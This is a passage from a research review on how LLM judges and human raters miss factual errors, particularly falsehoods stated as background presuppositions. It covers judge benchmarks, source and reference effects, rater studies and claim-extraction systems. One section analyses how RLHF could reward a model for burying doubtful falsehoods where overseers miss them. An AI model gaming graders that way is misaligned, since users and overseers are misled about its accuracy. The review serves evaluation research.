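A task can itself take a falsehood for granted, as when it asks for a proof of a false statement. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of judges grading university-level proofs, includes an algebra problem of this kind. Human graders gave the attempted proofs zero, and one noted that the solution missed the error in the statement. Nearly every leading AI judge gave them 0.9 out of 1.

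Judges also marked solvers down for rejecting a false premise. On a different problem, some solvers found a counterexample and pointed out the mistake. DeepSeek-V3 called for a significant deduction, and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview took off a tenth of the marks because the solver had dismissed the premise. A system trained on these verdicts would learn to go along with false premises.

The judges failed to reject something the task presupposed. But the false proofs also openly asserted falsehoods, such as the claim that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, and the judges missed those too, so presupposition can't be the whole explanation.

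*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared how models answer questions with false presuppositions and how they judge answers to them. It used the German FLEX questions about politicians and a second set of political questions. The judge received the question, an answer and an explicit statement of the false presupposition, then classified the answer as accepting the presupposition, rejecting it or leaving the matter unclear. Sieker and Zarrieß scored these verdicts against human labels.

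Mistral-7B rejected only 2% of the false premises when answering the FLEX questions, but it correctly judged just over 30% of the answers. GPT-4o did about equally well at answering and judging on FLEX, and better at judging on the other set. So a model that accepts a false premise can sometimes recognise when an answer has accepted one.

But GPT-4o's mistakes in the two roles were closely linked. It had rejected the false premise when answering 97% of the FLEX questions it judged correctly, but only 3% of those it misjudged. It mostly failed as a judge on questions that had already misled it, even though the researchers had spelled out the false premise. The link was weaker for the two smaller models.

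Sathyanathan and colleagues' judge also received the claim separately, and it performed about equally well however confidently the user had presupposed the claim. Neither test measures how often a judge would overlook a presupposition without this help.

Sieker and Zarrieß also tested whether models notice the wording that carries a presupposition. The models filled a gap in a German sentence by choosing between the equivalents of "the" and "a", or of "both" and "all". Separately, they judged whether finished sentences were appropriate. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word, but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges. The test involved no factual errors, but it suggests that models that use presuppositions correctly won't always notice when someone else has misused one.

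### No direct test of placement

Baker and Wagner had students look for the same false fact in main and subordinate clauses. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on LLM judges, giving them the same falsehood once as an assertion and once as a presupposition. Eight searches of the main preprint server for AI research, in several wordings, found no such test, though one may exist in a journal or under a different description.

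Two studies tested something similar on other tasks. Davide and Collovà compared presupposed and openly stated falsehoods, but with a small model that was answering questions. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) tested whether models could tell if one sentence followed from another, then put the first sentence after a trigger such as "realise", which shouldn't have changed the right answer. OpenAI's models became more likely to say that the second sentence followed, whether or not it did, while Llama 2 didn't show this bias. Those models are old, though, and they were drawing inferences, not checking facts.

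The human results don't settle the question either. People have limited attention and may check a subordinate clause less carefully, whereas a language model processes every word of a short answer, so placement could matter less to a judge. But the judges in Taşaltı and colleagues' study also processed every word, and the wrong numbers in the working hardly affected their verdicts.

Placement can have a large effect even when a judge's average accuracy is high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly in 97% of Li and colleagues' pairs with an invented fact. If a fifth of those facts were stated as background, and all its mistakes were on those pairs, it would have chosen wrongly in 15% of them. Since a judge that misses an error still guesses right half the time, it could have missed 30% of the background errors.

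Li and colleagues have released their answer pairs, so a researcher could sort the 523 invented facts by whether the sentence containing each one asserts it. That would give only a rough estimate, because some facts are harder to detect than others. A better test would be to rewrite each sentence so that the same invented fact appears once as an assertion and once as a presupposition, and have judges score each version by itself.

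## LLM judges with and without the source material

Many of the judges in the planted-error tests had only the answers and their own knowledge. Such a judge may fail to flag a false detail because it overlooks the detail or because it lacks the facts to check it. Researchers can estimate how much the missing facts matter by running the same judge on the same answers with and without those facts. Several have done this, but none compared falsehoods asserted directly with falsehoods taken for granted, so their results are about errors in general.

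### The same judge with and without the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who all work for the company Hosho, used seven public datasets. These cover answers based on retrieved documents, news summaries, fact-checking, short answers and dialogue, translation, instruction following and arithmetic. In one condition, the LLM judge saw the output alone or with the user's question. In the other, it also saw the material that the output had to respect, such as the article being summarized.

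In one case, a user asked what it typically costs to add a second storey to a house. The AI system found three passages on the subject and replied that they didn't contain enough information to give a figure. But one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, potentially rising to $400 or $500. The judge read the answer three times without the passages and found nothing wrong, but flagged it when it could read them. The answer stated its false claim outright rather than as background, so placement doesn't explain why the judge missed it. Without the passages, the judge couldn't tell whether they contained a price.

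The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of correct items it leaves alone. If D is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate, balanced accuracy is (D + 1 − F)/2. A judge that flags everything scores 0.5, the same as chance, because D and F are both 1.

The researchers tested three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people had checked against documents. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them, so access to the documents mattered much more than the choice of judge. Newer models probably have more factual knowledge, but they still can't check a claim against a document they aren't given.

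The next table breaks down the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the datasets. Each cell gives the figure without the source, then with it. The detection rates for claims can be calculated from the other two columns.

| What the judge assessed | Balanced accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims (LLM-AggreFact) | 0.575 → 0.795 | 58% → 74% | 43% → 15% |
| Sentences in news summaries (FRANK) | 0.565 → 0.769 | 93% → 84% | 80% → 31% |
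| Short answers (HaluEval) | 0.645 → 0.852 | 83% → 85% | 54% → 15% |

Giving the judge the source mainly reduced how often it flagged correct text. The detection rate rose clearly for the claims, hardly changed for the short answers and fell for the summaries. The high detection rate for summaries without the article is weak evidence that the judge could recognize falsehoods, because a judge that flags 80% of correct sentences will also flag most false ones.

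On RAGTruth, the dataset that includes the house question, the source's effect on detection depends on what the researchers counted as a detected error. When they used a small model to match the judges' complaints to errors that people had marked, the detection rate rose from 65% without the source to 91% with it. When they counted any complaint that quoted the faulty text, the rate was 95% without the source and 92% with it. The evidence that sources make verdicts more accurate is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help judges notice more errors.

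Giving LLM judges the source material helped most when the evidence of an error was outside the answer, and it sometimes made their judgments worse. On summaries of long documents, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700 with the source. In two sets of translations out of English, the share of errors the judge found fell by 7 and 11 percentage points when it could see the original text.

False alarms can do damage when a system acts on them. In one test, models revised their own responses, and a program checked how many of the user's requirements each response met. The original responses met 84% of the requirements. That share fell to 70% after feedback from a judge that had not seen the requirements, but rose to 88% after feedback from one that had. Telling the models to revise, without giving them feedback, raised it to 87%.

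Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 specific predictions, many of them based on a theory of how machines regulate themselves. They tested 81, of which 32 met the target they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. Most of the theory's numerical predictions failed, but the gap between judges with and without the source held up. The predictions were in a private repository, so outsiders could not confirm when they were written. Nobody checked the automatic scoring by hand.

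### How much of the source a judge needs

A judge may need only a small part of the source. For 166 RAGTruth answers, the researchers gave the judge the three source sentences closest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the method missed its target. In another version, the judge saw the whole source with its sentences numbered and had to cite one for each error it reported. False alarms fell to 2.88, and the detection rate dropped by half a point. Only 33 of the answers were error-free, so the false alarm figures are rough.

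Selecting the source sentences closest to a claim could work less well for background errors. If the method treats "The late-afternoon earthquake broke the water mains" as one claim about the mains, the closest sentences may describe broken pipes without mentioning when the earthquake happened. Checking the answer claim by claim would avoid this only if the time were treated as a separate claim.

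Giving a judge the wrong material can be worse than giving it none. When the judge received a source that belonged to a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Even a correct reference answer could cause false alarms. On the news summaries, adding a good human-written summary to the article raised the false alarm rate from 31% to 70%, apparently because the judge flagged true statements that the human summary had left out. On HaluEval's short questions, which have a single correct answer, a reference answer helped more than the source did.

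### A small model that compares texts

Kumar and colleagues built a checker that doesn't generate text, using a small entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. It links the claims in an answer to sentences in the source and looks for claims that the source contradicts or fails to support. On 390 RAGTruth answers, the checker found 92.7% of the marked errors, while Gemini 2.5 Flash with the source found 91.5%. The checker also raised fewer false alarms per error-free answer (5.6 versus 7.5).

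The checker did little better than chance on summaries. On 200 pairs from HaluEval, it flagged 96% of the false summaries but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. Summaries reword their sources, and the entailment model treated reworded claims as unsupported.

Without the system of links, the same entailment model found only 64% of the errors in RAGTruth. Its median score for how well the source supported a claim was 0.986 for claims with an error and 0.995 for claims without one. This resembles the partial matching that psychologists proposed to explain why people miss the error in the Moses question. The sentence about the late-afternoon earthquake could also get a high score, because a source would confirm nearly everything else in it.

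### Judging without a reference answer

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages. It first measured what they knew about the task they were grading, then varied whether and where the prompt included a reference answer. With neither a source nor a reference answer, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding a reference answer reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgements on a sample.

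*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similar generosity in twelve judges, whose scores for responses to 5,000 prompts bunched near the top of the scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, objected to too much in the tests without a source. The difference may come from the instructions, because Gemini's prompt listed types of error to look for, while the other judges gave a verdict or an overall rating.

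*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers a simple model of judging without a reference. The judge works out its own answer and accepts the candidate answer if the two agree. Suppose a question has k possible answers, the judge gets it right with probability c, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong answers. It then accepts a correct answer with probability c and any given wrong answer with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). With k = 4 and c = 0.7, it accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. When c = 1/k, the two probabilities are equal, so the verdict gives no information about whether the candidate answer is correct.

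The results of *No Free Labels* (2025) fit this model. Without a reference, judges agreed closely with human experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. References written by experts largely solved the problem. But real judges' mistakes aren't spread evenly, and a judge may share a misconception with the model it is grading. GPT-4o, for example, mostly misjudged answers to the questions about politicians that had already misled it.

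The model also suggests how a knowledgeable judge could miss a background error. A judge that works out why the fires lasted so long will conclude that broken water mains were the cause and accept an answer that gives the same cause. It doesn't have to work out when the earthquake struck, so it could miss a wrong date. *Competence, Not Accuracy* limits its model to tasks with a single answer and doesn't test this.

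An answer key doesn't make a weak judge reliable. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used 4,530 answers to questions about a type of solar cell. Two small open-weight judges could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones without the key. With it, one of them, Qwen3-8B, still accepted 17% of the wrong answers and rejected 7% of the right ones. It marked 32.5% of the answers as right, although these error rates imply that only about 20% were.

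### A false solution in the judge's instructions

A falsehood can also be in the material that a developer gives the judge, not just in the answer or the user's question. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. The models marked each answer without a solution, with the correct solution, and with a false one. The researchers made the false solutions by having DeepSeek-V3.2 alter the correct ones, for example by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or making it ten times too large or small.

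The table shows how far the models' marks were from the human marks on average, as a percentage of the marks available.

| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |

Correct solutions made every judge more accurate, especially at catching plausible wrong answers. Without a solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. With the correct solution, that happened only twice.

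Every judge was much less accurate with a false solution than with no solution. For five questions worth more than one mark, all five models gave zero to answers that the human markers considered fully correct. The judges still ranked answers fairly well. The correlation between Claude Opus 4.5's ranking and the human one was 0.82 without a solution, 0.89 with the correct one and 0.72 with the false one.

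The judges were told to compare each answer with the "model solution" and mark strictly, and they had to return a mark without writing out any reasoning, so they had little chance to object. The term "model solution" implies that the solution is right, so the judges received the falsehood as background. The researchers didn't test a prompt that said outright that the solution was correct, or one that warned that it might be wrong. The experiment therefore shows that judges will go along with a false background assumption in their instructions, but not whether presenting it as background made them more likely to do so.

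LLM judges don't always defer to a false reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 judges to grade answers by a reference answer, then replaced it with a wrong one. On science questions, GPT-4o's grades followed the original reference 98.5% of the time, but 49.8% of the time when the replacement was a random answer of the same general type, such as another person's name. It often rejected answers that matched the false reference. The researchers count this as a failure because the judge's task was to follow the reference, but it also means GPT-4o was relying on its own knowledge.

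GPT-4o followed the false reference more often when the wrong answer was plausible (77.1% of the time). GPT-5 followed even the random references 95.3% of the time, although the researchers had kept only references that conflicted with what the judges believed. It apparently granted a premise that it would have rejected if asked, as Lewis's listener can for the sake of argument.

The judges in the physics study may have deferred more than GPT-4o did because they couldn't recall the answers. Models have memorized many science facts, but usually not the result of a particular calculation. GPT-5's results suggest another explanation, that newer models follow grading instructions more closely. Either way, a developer can't count on a judge to report a mistake in the reference it receives.

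### When the judge has the facts

A judge that has the right source can still miss unsupported claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about a quarter of those in LLM-AggreFact when given the documents, but the researchers didn't record how many of the missed claims were background details. Studying the relevant facts beforehand did little to help people notice the error in questions like the Moses one. No one has tested whether the same is true of LLM judges and presupposed errors.

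The grading rules can also require a judge to disregard a background error. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, built FactForm, a grader that looks up facts on Wikipedia when an answer doesn't match the reference. It addresses a different problem, that judges reject correct answers missing from an incomplete list of references. On new questions, FactForm's average error was 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders. The improvement came from accepting more correct answers. FactForm scored wrong answers higher than a yes-or-no judge did, at 0.073 on average compared with 0.027.

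FactForm lowers a score for a "material error", which it defines as a false statement about what the user asked. In the earthquake example, the user asked about the fires, so the wrong time of day would not count. The grader could have the correct time in its evidence and still give the answer that says late afternoon close to full marks.

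## People grading AI answers, and what training on their verdicts rewards

Developers still use human verdicts to train and select many AI systems, and they often check LLM judges by how well they agree with people. But people miss many of the factual errors in AI answers, even when they know the subject or can search the web. The rater studies below didn't vary whether an answer asserted an error or took it for granted, so their results are about errors in general.

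### Older studies of planted errors and confident wording

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave people and LLM judges the same pairs of long factual answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote both answers in each pair, and the researchers put factual errors into one of them. Three non-experts judged every pair. On average, they called 18% of the pairs a tie and chose the answer without the added errors in 77% of the rest.

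They therefore judged 63% of all pairs correctly and 19% incorrectly. If people who missed the errors but still made a choice were guessing, they would also have guessed correctly on about 19% of the pairs, which means they found the errors in only about 44%.

GPT-4o chose the sound answer 63% of the time when the prompt just asked for the better one, and 78% when a longer prompt told it to write its own answer first. With a tool that checked facts on the web, it scored 81% with the short prompt and 80% with the long one. So whether the people did better than GPT-4o depended on its prompt. The human figure may also overstate their accuracy, because it leaves out ties, which were probably the harder pairs. GPT-4o is also long out of date. In Li and colleagues' tests, it did much worse on invented facts than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a current judge would probably have a clearer lead over these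 raters.

An even older study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), looked at how an answer's tone affects the errors people report. The researchers told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, checking facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers. The table shows the share of answers in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused the request.

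| Tone the model was told to use | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None specified | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors.

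Hosking and colleagues call the authoritative answers "assertive", by which they mean confident in tone. This is different from asserting something instead of presupposing it, but tone and presupposition could interact, because a hedge usually applies only to the main claim. In "The late-afternoon earthquake probably broke the water mains", the word "probably" applies to whether the earthquake broke the mains, not to when it happened. A cautious tone might therefore lead a grader to check the cause of the damage and still accept the time of day. The study didn't test this.

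The crowdworkers' general impression of an answer also seems to have affected how they judged its facts. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer that belonged to a different question, the crowdworkers marked it down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance, although the swap had not made it any less accurate. An answer that makes a good impression may likewise get a better rating for accuracy than it deserves.

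### What experts and other raters miss

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) found that individual raters caught only about a fifth of the errors in medical answers. The study covered 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. The raters were medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole, then marked errors section by section. GPT-5 also checked the sections. When raters disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, medical experts and professional fact-checkers decided whether the section contained an error.

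| Who looked for errors | Share found, according to medical experts | Share found, according to fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| An individual rater | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-5, original run | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-5, new runs | 67% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59% | 65% |

GPT-5's original run had an advantage because what it flagged helped determine which sections the reviewers saw. The new runs are a fairer test, and Gemini's are probably the fairest, since a second GPT-5 run tends to flag the same things as the first.

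The medical professionals found a smaller share of the errors than the students or the AI researchers. This may be because only the students and AI researchers were instructed to find at least one source. A doctor who relies on memory may accept a statement that a student would look up.

In 35% of their judgements, made before reading anyone's comments, the reviewing medical experts found a major error. The researchers had also told GPT-4.1 to insert an error into each of 140 answers. In 35 sections, neither the raters nor GPT-5 reported the error GPT-4.1 had been told to insert.

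The 20% figure may still make the raters look worse than they were. The reviewers counted some faulty citations and missing information as errors, though the raters' instructions had left these out. They also read the comments from GPT-5 and the raters before deciding, which changed "no error" to "error" in 8% of the medical experts' judgements. When two reviewers checked the same section, fact-checkers reached the same verdict 67% of the time and medical experts 81% of the time.

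The raters' marks for whole answers were an even poorer guide to errors. Most of the longer answers with a perfect average accuracy mark had an error in at least one section. Among short answers with an error in every section, the most common mark was still "fully accurate". A developer who collects only one overall mark per answer would learn little about errors in individual phrases.

These misses also distort how developers measure LLM judges. The raters unanimously found an error in only six sections. If Cecil and Freedman had treated only unanimous human verdicts as correct, just 2% of GPT-5's complaints would have counted as right. After the expert review, 90% counted as right. Tuning a judge to match the original raters would have taught it to stop reporting real errors.

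Human labellers missed errors in other datasets too. Cecil and Freedman had medical experts review 65 sections of another medical dataset. GPT-5 had found an error in each section, but the original annotators had not. The experts confirmed an error in 51. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that people had labelled consistent with their sources. The researchers had a language model suggest possible errors, then checked them by hand.

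LLM judges don't outperform people at every kind of grading. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave models the entrance exam for the Polish tribunal that hears disputes over public contracts. The LLM judges' marks often diverged from the official examining committee's. Marking a written legal judgment involves much more than finding false statements, so an LLM judge could be good at one and poor at the other.

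### Search access and time

Searching the web doesn't make raters reliable. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers research single sentences from Gemini's answers, 1,918 in all, and decide whether each was accurate. Individual workers matched a more careful human verdict 75% of the time, and their majority vote matched it 81% of the time. An AI rater that split sentences into claims and searched for evidence matched it 88% of the time. These figures include correct verdicts on accurate sentences, so they aren't detection rates and can't be compared directly with Cecil and Freedman's.

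In a later round, workers from the same pool reached 83%. The researchers attribute the improvement to practice, but the workers had also slowed down, from about 25 sentences an hour in the first round to 13 in the later one, or more than four and a half minutes per sentence. The later rate includes workers who had help from the AI. The extra time may account for some of the improvement, and a grader with a long answer to check rarely has four minutes for each sentence.

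People still did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Their majority vote was right on 71% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89%.

On the same 280 sentences, workers did slightly better when they saw search results and quotations the AI had selected (73%, compared with 69% without help). When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong. In the later round, the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, possibly because the workers had become better at finding evidence themselves.

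A worker who judges one sentence at a time has less text to get through but may still not think to look up a detail mentioned in passing. Jain and colleagues didn't report which part of each inaccurate sentence was wrong.

### Long answers with many references

Raters may also judge accuracy by how thorough an answer looks. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three academics from their own team evaluate answers by ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat over three rounds. The evaluators tended to treat dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They sometimes faulted clear and complete answers for being brief.

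Evaluators also missed small errors in long answers. When asked about refunds for a delayed bus, Le Chat gave the rules for flights and a wrong number for the bus company. None of the evaluators reported either problem.

The third round used questions about things that don't exist, and the form included a specific item on incorrect content. One question was about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education. Le Chat replied that the charter, "adopted in May 2025", had introduced several changes. This takes the charter's existence for granted, and all three evaluators objected. Gemini correctly said that there was no such charter, but went on to list changes based on other UNESCO documents. None of the evaluators objected to that speculation.

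So people can catch a presupposed falsehood, at least when the whole answer depends on it. Le Chat's error was close to catastrophic in Yablo's sense, unlike the late-afternoon earthquake, because almost none of the answer was left without the charter. But the two UNESCO answers differed in many ways besides where the false claim appeared, and three evaluators are too few to estimate how often people miss either kind of error.

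### The price of a falsehood in training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training a model on human approval can make people misjudge its answers more often. If overseers also miss falsehoods more often when they are stated as background than when they are main claims, this training could in principle reward a model for stating falsehoods as background.

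If an answer loses one point whenever the overseer reports a falsehood in it, then at the detection rates from Baker and Wagner's second experiment, it would lose an average of 0.80 points for a falsehood asserted in a main clause and 0.69 for one backgrounded in a "which" clause. Backgrounding the falsehood would reduce the average penalty by 0.11 points, or about 14%. The rates come from students reading short paragraphs, so the calculation illustrates the incentive but doesn't estimate its size for any real AI system.

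The smaller penalty for a backgrounded falsehood could decide whether a false detail is worth including. Suppose that giving the time of the earthquake makes the answer look better informed and adds 0.75 points to its score. If the time is wrong, asserting it lowers the score by 0.05 points overall, but mentioning it in passing raises the score by 0.06. If the detail added less than 0.69 points, the model would score higher by leaving it out. If it added more than 0.80, even asserting the falsehood would raise the score, though mentioning it in passing would raise it more.

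When an overseer chooses between two answers, the advantage of stating a falsehood as background depends on how she reads them. Suppose both answers contain the same falsehood, one in its main claim and the other in its background, and are otherwise equally good. If she checks each separately and picks at random when she catches the falsehood in both or neither, she will prefer the answer that states it as background 55.5% of the time. But if noticing the falsehood in one answer leads her to find it in the other, she has no reason to prefer either.

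### When training could exploit the gap

Training usually rewards replacing a falsehood with the truth much more than moving it into the background. Suppose overseers wrongly object to 10% of true details, so that a true detail loses 0.10 points on average. Replacing an asserted falsehood with the truth then gains 0.70 points, while moving it into the background gains only 0.11. A model that knows when the earthquake struck therefore scores much better by giving the right time.

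The gap therefore matters mainly for details the model may well get wrong. If the model has a probability q of being right about a detail, and overseers object to true details equally often whether or not they are backgrounded, backgrounding the detail reduces the average penalty by 0.11 × (1 − q) points. That is 0.055 points for a detail the model has an even chance of getting right, and 0.011 for one it gets right nine times out of ten. Leaving out a doubtful detail avoids the penalty altogether, so the incentive to background it also depends on how much overseers reward detail.

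It is also stronger for side details than for the answer itself. If a user asks when the earthquake struck, an overseer would probably mark down an answer that mentioned the time only in passing. If the user asks about the fires instead, nobody expects a separate sentence about the time.

Noise makes the gap harder to learn. Even if nothing else affected the scores, a developer would need about 124 graded examples of each version for the 0.11-point difference to reach twice its standard error. If other differences between answers also made scores vary, with a standard deviation of one point, the developer would need about 785 of each. And if only one answer in 100 contained a suitable falsehood, collecting those 1,570 examples would require about 157,000 graded answers.

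Human verdicts on errors are noisy. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), one person marked 176 errors and another marked 154 in the same summaries, and the higher of two overlap scores for their marks was only 0.34 out of 1.

Random noise doesn't remove the incentive, however, because even a statistically insignificant average advantage can build up over many training updates. If the developer uses a reward model, the effect depends largely on what that model has learned. A reward model trained on only a few relevant examples may give both versions the same score, leaving nothing to exploit. But if it learns that errors mentioned in passing rarely matter, it will score every answer accordingly.

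Developers also commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of backgrounding a given falsehood, rather than asserting it, by e^(0.11/β). The odds triple with a weak penalty of β = 0.1 but rise by only 12% with β = 1. But at β = 0.1, training also multiplies the odds of giving the true detail rather than the backgrounded falsehood by about 365, provided the model can produce the true version.

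It is an open question whether models learn to shift falsehoods into the background. The studies described here didn't compare where a model put its falsehoods before and after training. Garassino and colleagues' results on ChatGPT's campaign speeches don't settle the question, because they had no untrained version of the model for comparison. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes answers sound more confident, but an answer can sound more confident without presupposing more.

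To test whether training shifts false details into the background, researchers could give a model the same questions before and after training, have fact-checkers find every false detail, and record whether each answer asserts it or mentions it in passing. They would need to do the same for true details, because training might change how often the model uses "which" clauses and similar constructions in general. If training rewards putting falsehoods in the background, false and doubtful details should move there more than well-established ones.

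## Restating background as separate claims before grading

If graders miss more errors in the background than in main claims, one remedy is to extract every background claim before grading. The grader would then read "The earthquake struck in the late afternoon" as a separate claim and have to accept or reject it. Systems that break AI answers into claims have existed since 2023, but the studies described here didn't compare how often these systems extract presupposed and asserted falsehoods. Unless noted, the studies' figures are for claims and errors in general.

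### The earthquake answer, step by step

The first step is to split the answer into sentences, and the earthquake answer has only one: "The late-afternoon earthquake broke the water mains."

The second step is to list what the sentence takes for granted. "The" presupposes an earthquake and some water mains, and "late-afternoon" adds a time. The negation test helps find these assumptions. The user's question has premises too, such as that the fires burned for days.

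The third step is to rewrite each item as a claim that makes sense to someone who hasn't seen the answer. The grader then looks for evidence on each claim and labels it true, false or unsupported.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An earthquake struck San Francisco in 1906. | The question | True |
| Fires burned there for days afterwards. | The question | True |
| San Francisco had water mains. | "The water mains" | True |
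| The earthquake struck in the late afternoon. | "Late-afternoon" | False |
| The earthquake broke the city's water mains. | The main point | True |
| The broken mains help explain why the fires lasted so long. | The answer's link to the question | True |

The fifth claim leaves out the time of day on purpose. If it began "The late-afternoon earthquake", the falsehood would again be background, in a claim about pipes. A separate claim about the time also gets its own search for evidence.

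The last step is to turn the labels into a verdict. A simple percentage gives this answer five out of six, or 83%, but a grader could raise that score by listing more obvious truths. *Navigating the Noisy Crowd* (Gong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter rule, under which one false part makes a whole statement false. The earthquake answer fails under that rule, although it tells the user why the fires lasted. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) labels each claim by whether it answers the question directly, adds related information or is irrelevant. With such labels, a grader can report that the answer to the question is right and one side detail is wrong, and the developer can decide how heavily to penalize the error.

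### How extraction systems work

Most automatic fact-checkers have three parts, according to *OpenFactCheck* (Iqbal, Wang and colleagues, 2024). One breaks the text into claims, another finds evidence for each claim, and a third decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

FActScore, one of the first such systems (2023), has a language model list the separate facts in each sentence and reports what share of them Wikipedia supports. Because the model sees only one sentence at a time, many facts come out incomplete, with a "he" or "it" that refers to nothing. SAFE, from 2024, adds a step that rewrites each fact using the rest of the answer, and then checks it with Google searches. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFact* that Factcheck-GPT, which reads the whole answer at once, produces more self-contained claims but omits many important ones. Their own system starts from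 SAFE's output and has three models look for incomplete or missing facts, which it then repairs.

Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) introduce in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, treats each sentence in three stages:

1. It removes anything that nobody could verify. For example, it drops "mind blowing" from a sentence about how fast a neutron star can spin, but keeps the figure of 600 rotations per second.
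2. It looks for ambiguity and tries to resolve it from the question and the surrounding sentences. If it can't, it sets the whole sentence aside, including any parts that are clear.
3. It breaks what remains into claims and puts any context it has inferred in square brackets.

The second stage prevents the system from checking a misreading of the answer. But if Claimify sets a sentence aside, any false details in it are never checked.

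### Whether background content survives extraction

Metropolitansky and Larson had people label whether sentences contained a verifiable claim. Under their guidelines, several kinds of background content count as verifiable claims. For example, "The partnership between Company X and Company Y illustrates the power of innovation" qualifies because it conveys that there is a partnership, and "John, the CEO of Company X, is a notable example of strong leadership" because it conveys that John is the CEO.

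The main point of each of these sentences is an opinion, so only the background can be checked. In the earthquake sentence, the main point is factual too, so an extractor could stop after finding it and leave out the background.

Metropolitansky and Larson treated another presupposition differently. One sentence mentioned "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed", and a model extracted the claim that light always travels at a constant speed. When they reviewed the output, they counted this as an error because it turned one person's view into a general statement. But "recognition", like "realise", normally presupposes that what follows is true, so a falsehood after it should count against the answer.

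Other systems' instructions could lead a model to leave presuppositions where they are:

- The prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) defines a claim as "an assertion that could be true or false" and forbids adding new claims. It also tells the model to prefer listing too many claims to missing some, so the result may depend on how the model reads "assertion".
- In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), the model has to copy claims exactly as written, without rephrasing or interpreting them. This stops it from silently correcting an error, for instance by changing "late-afternoon" to "early-morning". But an exact copy of the earthquake sentence leaves the false time in the background.
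- Niwa and colleagues' extraction procedure does mention presuppositions, but as context to add to other claims. That makes a claim easier to understand on its own, and could also put the false time straight back into the claim about the mains.

*Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026), which analyses claims in tweets, counts extracting implicit premises as a mistake. In the great majority of its errors, the model listed premises or consequences of what a tweet explicitly claimed. That definition of an error is sensible for a study of what people say on Twitter, but a grader looking for hidden falsehoods needs some of what it excludes, though an argument's unstated premises aren't always presuppositions in the linguist's sense.

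### Methods that look for presuppositions

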